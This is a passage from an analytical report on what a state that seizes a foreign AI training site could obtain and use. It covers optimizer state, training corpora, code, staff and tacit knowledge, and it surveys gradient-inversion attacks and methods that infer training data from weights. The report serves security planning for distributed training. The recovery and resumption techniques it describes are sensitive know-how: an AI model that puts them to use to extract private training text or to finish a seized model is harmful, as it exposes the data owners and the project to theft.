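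Most of that jump probably came from the new text. The learning rate during those 100 steps was at most a tenth of its peak, so the weights had barely moved. The loss was still 0.98 at the end of the phase, 240,000 steps later, which suggests the new text was harder to predict. The restart did not make the run less stable either. Engineers rolled the run back to earlier checkpoints 29 times before the change and 11 times after it.

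If the host followed the same procedure and the model learned nothing during the 1,000 warm-up steps, the host would lose 0.26% of the illustrative run, or 28 hours at the seized site. Lacking the optimizer state would therefore set back a host with a complete set of weights by about a day.

Choosing the wrong learning rate could do more harm. In the 2024 experiments, raising the rate again on a model whose learning rate had already decayed increased the loss on the original text by up to 0.1 at the usual peak rate and by 0.2 at twice that rate, and the loss was slow to recover. A host that seizes the model mid-run should resume at the rate in use at the time and no higher. That rate is recorded in the settings file or the logs.

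In some cases, training goes better without the old statistics. Many developers save memory by storing them in 16 bits or fewer, where a small change can round back to the old value. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, calculate that with 16-bit storage and β₂ at 0.999, about 95% of updates leave v unchanged. Clearing such statistics helped in their experiments, though often much less when the statistics were stored at full precision. *MISA* (2025) describes a method that trains a few parts of a model at a time and clears the statistics at each switch. Keeping them made pretraining worse, and the method's developers say they have no good explanation.

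The old gradient averages are even less useful to a host with only one stage, because the gradients change completely once the host connects that stage to new, untrained layers.

### What changes with Muon

Adam is still the usual choice for pretraining. *AdamPM* (2026) cites a Stanford survey from the same year that calls it the robust default. But some developers have trained very large models with Muon, including Kimi K2. Muon keeps one statistic per weight for the model's matrices, a running sum of gradients M:

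M ← βM + G

W ← W − ηO

G is the gradient with respect to a whole matrix W, and O is approximately the nearest matrix to M that stretches all directions equally. If the illustrative run used Muon, its training state would shrink from 12 TB to about 8 TB.

Restarting should be slightly easier than with Adam, because the size of O does not depend on the size of M. The first steps would therefore not be too large, although their direction would be noisier until M built up again.

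However, the host should keep using the same optimizer. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, pretrained two models with 561 million weights, one with Adam and one with Muon, and fine-tuned each with both optimizers. Switching raised the final perplexity by about 1% for the Adam model and 3% for the Muon model. Llama 2 7B, which was pretrained with Adam, scored 61.7% on school mathematics problems after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% after fine-tuning with Muon. These were short fine-tuning runs, and the effect might be smaller or larger in resumed pretraining. The host can easily avoid switching, since the settings file names the optimizer and the checkpoint contains two statistics per weight for Adam or one for Muon.

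### How much text a site holds

Before training, software converts the text into token numbers, shuffles it and divides it into files called shards. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is too large for 16-bit numbers, so programs usually store each token in 32 bits. The illustrative run's 20 trillion tokens therefore take up 80 TB, which fits on three large hard disks. The project may well copy the whole corpus to every site for convenience.

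It can expose less by streaming the text, sending each shard shortly before the site needs it and deleting it afterwards. A site with a full copy of the model reads about 2 megabytes of text a second, which an ordinary home connection can carry. The table shows what the host would find on the disks.

| Arrangement | Tokens at the site | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus copied to every site | 20 trillion | 80 TB |
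| Full copies of the model, each site storing its own share | 4 trillion | 16 TB |
| Full copies of the model, text streamed a day ahead | 44 billion | 0.18 TB |
| First stage, text streamed a day ahead | 222 billion | 0.9 TB |
| Middle stage | none | none |

Streaming protects the training text only if the host isn't already copying it. All the text that passes through one full-copy site in 90 days fits on a single disk, whereas recording activations would take thousands of disks.

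Text is also easy to carry across a border. Huang and Lin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips. At a Malaysian data center, the engineers trained a model on about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips, then took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

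Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives the figure as 80 TB per drive, or 4.8 petabytes in all. In the original wording, 80 TB is the total for all 60 drives, or about 1.3 TB each. The report relies on unnamed sources and does not name the company. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the Malaysian government was still checking the report the following week.

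Huang and Lin write that the engineers chose to fly because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. At 1 gigabit a second, 80 TB takes just over a week, so they must have expected a much slower connection. A host state that had seized a site could import a corpus by plane or over the internet.

### Text that is hard to replace

Much of a frontier corpus comes from the public web, so the host can download a substitute. Four of the K2-Horizon models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, slightly more than the illustrative run uses. The institute has released 21.6 TB of training data, less than 22 trillion tokens would take up at 32 bits each. This is probably because the files are compressed and omit some text that is available elsewhere.

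Changing to a different corpus does little harm if the host keeps a sample of the original. The 2024 team trained a model with 10 billion weights on 300 billion tokens from one English collection, then on 300 billion from another. When the second phase included no text from the first collection, the loss on that collection rose from 1.75 to 1.98. When 5% of the second-phase text came from the first collection, the loss rose only to 1.79. The average loss over both collections in the 5% case was 1.89, compared with 1.87 for a model trained on a mixture of the two from the start.

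A host that seized the illustrative model 70% of the way through training would have 6 trillion tokens left to train on. If 5% of those were old text, the host would need 300 billion old tokens, which a full-copy site receives in a week. A bigger change in the training data needs a larger share of old text. The team used 25% when it switched a smaller model from English to German.

Synthetic text is also replaceable. About 10 trillion of the K2-Horizon tokens came from other models, which rewrote web pages, solved mathematics problems and explained code. Generating a token takes about two operations for each weight in use. An open model that uses 32 billion weights per token would therefore need 6.4 × 10²³ operations to generate 10 trillion tokens, which is half a percent of the illustrative run. The seized site could perform that many operations in about two and a half days of training,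 but chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the work could take weeks. The main difficulty is deciding what to generate, but the institute has published the programs it used.

Licensed text would be harder to find elsewhere. If it is on the disks, the host can ignore the licence, but publishers are unlikely to sell the host any more text. Examples written or graded by experts are also scarce, because each one takes paid expert time. They fit in a small file, and the project has no reason to send them to a pretraining site. The same is true of the tasks and checking programs for reinforcement learning. A site seized early would probably also lack the text used later in pretraining. The institute changed its flagship model's training text about halfway through and finished with 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

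### Recovering text from gradients and weights

A host may also try to recover text that never reached its territory, such as health records that another country allowed the project to use only inside that country. If each site holds a full copy of the model, the host sees gradients or weight changes computed from that text.

In the basic attack, the attacker guesses a text, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the real one. *TAG* (2021) adapted this to transformers, the standard design for language models. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that the attack recovered up to half of the tokens on average from small models. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes later versions that used a second language model to favour guesses that read like real text.

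In 2024 Petrov and colleagues showed with their DAGER method that an attacker can sometimes recover training text exactly from gradients. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term for each token, and each term depends on that token's input vector. If the batch has fewer tokens than the width of the model, these vectors occupy only a subspace of the available space. The attacker can then check whether the vector for each token in the vocabulary lies in that subspace. *TIGER* (2026) also uses distances to such a subspace.

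This test fails on a large training run because the number of tokens far exceeds the model's width. Each site in the illustrative run processes about 10 million tokens per step, roughly 360 times the width of 28,672, so the input vectors span the whole space and every word in the vocabulary passes. If the sites use DiLoCo and exchange updates every 500 steps, each update combines about 5 billion tokens. The host could perhaps estimate what kind of text another site used, but it would have little chance of recovering individual records.

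Splitting the model into stages protects the training text less, because activations cross the border separately for each token. If the host had some matching pairs of text and activations, it could train a small network to convert activations back into text. The project should therefore assume that the host of a middle stage might be able to read the training text, even though no text is sent there.

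The weights also contain some information about the training text. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and used the difference to choose public documents similar to the fine-tuning data. A news classifier trained on the chosen documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the real data. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in a model's training mix and tests it on models as small as GPT-2 Small. A host with a complete model and an archive of checkpoints could try both methods to choose substitute text. Neither has been shown to work for a frontier pretraining run.

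### Code and settings

All the chips in a run normally execute the same program, so each site usually has the complete training code and its settings, including the learning rate, batch size and model design. This is true even of a stage site, which may hold only a fifth of the weights. Sites often also have the logs and the data recipe (the list of sources and their proportions), unless the project keeps these on a central server.

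One way to estimate the code's value is by how far the project's methods are ahead of published ones. If the project is L months ahead and the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, as in the trend Egan cites, a host limited to published methods needs 2^(L/8) times as much compute as one with the code. The table applies this formula to repeating the illustrative run from scratch at the seized site.

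| Project's lead over published methods | Compute without the code | Days at the site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 450 |
| 4 months | 1.41 | 636 |
| 6 months | 1.68 | 757 |
| 12 months | 2.83 | 1,273 |

The code would save about 30% of the compute if it is four months ahead of published methods, and about 40% if it is six months ahead. A single stage is unlikely to save more than half and may save much less, so the code could be the most valuable thing at the site for some host states.

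These figures are probably on the high side. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues argued that most of the measured progress came from a few large changes whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer design. Those changes are already widely known, so a few months of private refinements may save less than the trend implies, although a single unpublished breakthrough could save more.

The code also contains the results of experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in the previous year, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of released models. If exploratory work takes up 82% of the compute in a training effort, as Ai2 reports for some cases, the experiments use about 4.6 times as much as the final run. For the illustrative run, the seized site would need more than five years to repeat these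 experiments.

Choosing a single setting can take many experiments. For the K2-Horizon flagship, the institute first planned a batch size of 67 million tokens per step. It then trained small models of three widths with two batch sizes each, trying nine learning rates for every combination. After those 54 runs, it halved the planned batch size. A host that read the settings file would get the final number without having to run the experiments.

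But the host would not have had to repeat all of that work anyway, because the K2-Horizon release includes the logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code, and other developers have published good recipes. The settings also apply only to this model. To build a larger one, the host would need to know how the best values change with size and which ideas had failed. That information is more likely to be in the researchers' notes than on the training cluster.

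A project can keep those notes at headquarters and send the sites a compiled program instead of readable source code. Skilled programmers could still work out much of what the program does, but it would take them longer, and they would have no comments explaining why it was written that way.

### Who works at the site

Most people at a large data center are electricians who maintain the power supply, mechanics who maintain the cooling, or technicians who replace failed servers and cables. Many will be local, and the host state can often find others with similar skills. A smaller group, probably employed by the foreign partner, runs the network, storage and job scheduling, and some of them could work from abroad.

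The researchers who designed the model have little reason to be at the site. They start jobs and watch the loss curve over the network, usually from an office in another country. A host that suddenly seized the site would therefore get people who can keep the machines running, but perhaps nobody who knows why the model was designed the way it was. Brookings lists chips, software, training data and model weights as the high-value assets in such a building. The list omits staff, but it is nearly complete for a site run from abroad.

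The host could recruit its own citizens from the project's offices abroad or hire the project's former researchers. This would take time, and the best candidates might refuse to work for a government that had just seized their former employer's property.

### Knowledge that is not written down

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists of science Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, examines how much a weapons programme depends on its people. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing or from working alongside others, and cannot fully put into words. Designers at the American weapons laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that, besides computer programs and documents, a designer needed judgment about when to trust the calculations. New designers developed this judgment over years of work with experienced colleagues.

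MacKenzie and Spinardi also point to countries that had good information and still took years to build a bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until August 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, but it took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding in January 1947 to build one. Much of that time went into producing plutonium, so these delays overstate the effect of missing know-how.

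Training a model also requires judgment. Near step 199,555 of the K2-Horizon flagship's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Software restarted the run from a checkpoint 55 steps earlier, but five of the six attempts that got that far failed again at almost the same place. Going back about 3,500 steps solved that problem, but new spikes appeared a little later, and the software restarted the run from one checkpoint more than forty times. The institute had set no limit on restarts so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who would decide how far to go back.

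A newcomer could learn to handle this much faster than they could learn to design a bomb, because the loss curve shows within hours whether a change has worked and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. The institute has also published the episode, so this experience is no longer confined to its staff.

How much the missing experts matter depends on what the host wants to do. Finishing a run from a complete checkpoint mostly means operating an existing system. Iran faced a comparable problem in 1951, when it nationalised the British-owned oil company that ran the Abadan refinery, then the largest in the world. The last British staff left in early October. Iranian engineers kept part of the plant running for the home market, but Britain organised a boycott and Iran could sell almost no oil abroad. Production fell from 241 million barrels in 1950 to under 11 million in 1952. The loss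 of export markets did more damage than the loss of British staff, and a state that wants a model for its own use doesn't need foreign buyers.

Unfamiliar code would still delay the restart. The Chinese company in Huang and Lin's report spent more than eight weeks preparing its data and adjusting its training program before the trip to Malaysia, even though its engineers knew the system. If a host's team needed 90 days to restart the illustrative run from a checkpoint at 70%, pretraining would finish after 225 days instead of 135.

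No team has published a working method for rebuilding a model of this scale around one seized stage, so the host would need researchers who could invent one. Keeping such researchers out of the host's reach therefore protects a split model much better than it protects a full copy.

### When AI systems write the code

AI systems now write most of the code at some laboratories, which weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. A host's engineers could ask an open model to explain the seized program, convert the checkpoints to a new layout and trace faults in the cluster. AI systems are well suited to these tasks because the engineers can test the results, and their help might eliminate much of the 90-day delay.

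The change also leaves more knowledge in writing. Engineers who settle a question in conversation may never record their reasons, but to give the work to an AI system they have to write down what they want, and the system produces plans, test results and explanations. If the site stores those records, the host gets part of what it would otherwise have had to learn from the staff. If the site also serves the model that wrote the code, the host may get that model's weights.

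Apart from the coding, someone still has to choose which experiments should get weeks of computing time and notice when a good score is misleading. Current AI systems can help with these decisions, but generating a large share of the code does not prove that they can make such decisions alone. A project can also keep its best coding model and the records of its use away from the training sites, since running a training step requires neither.
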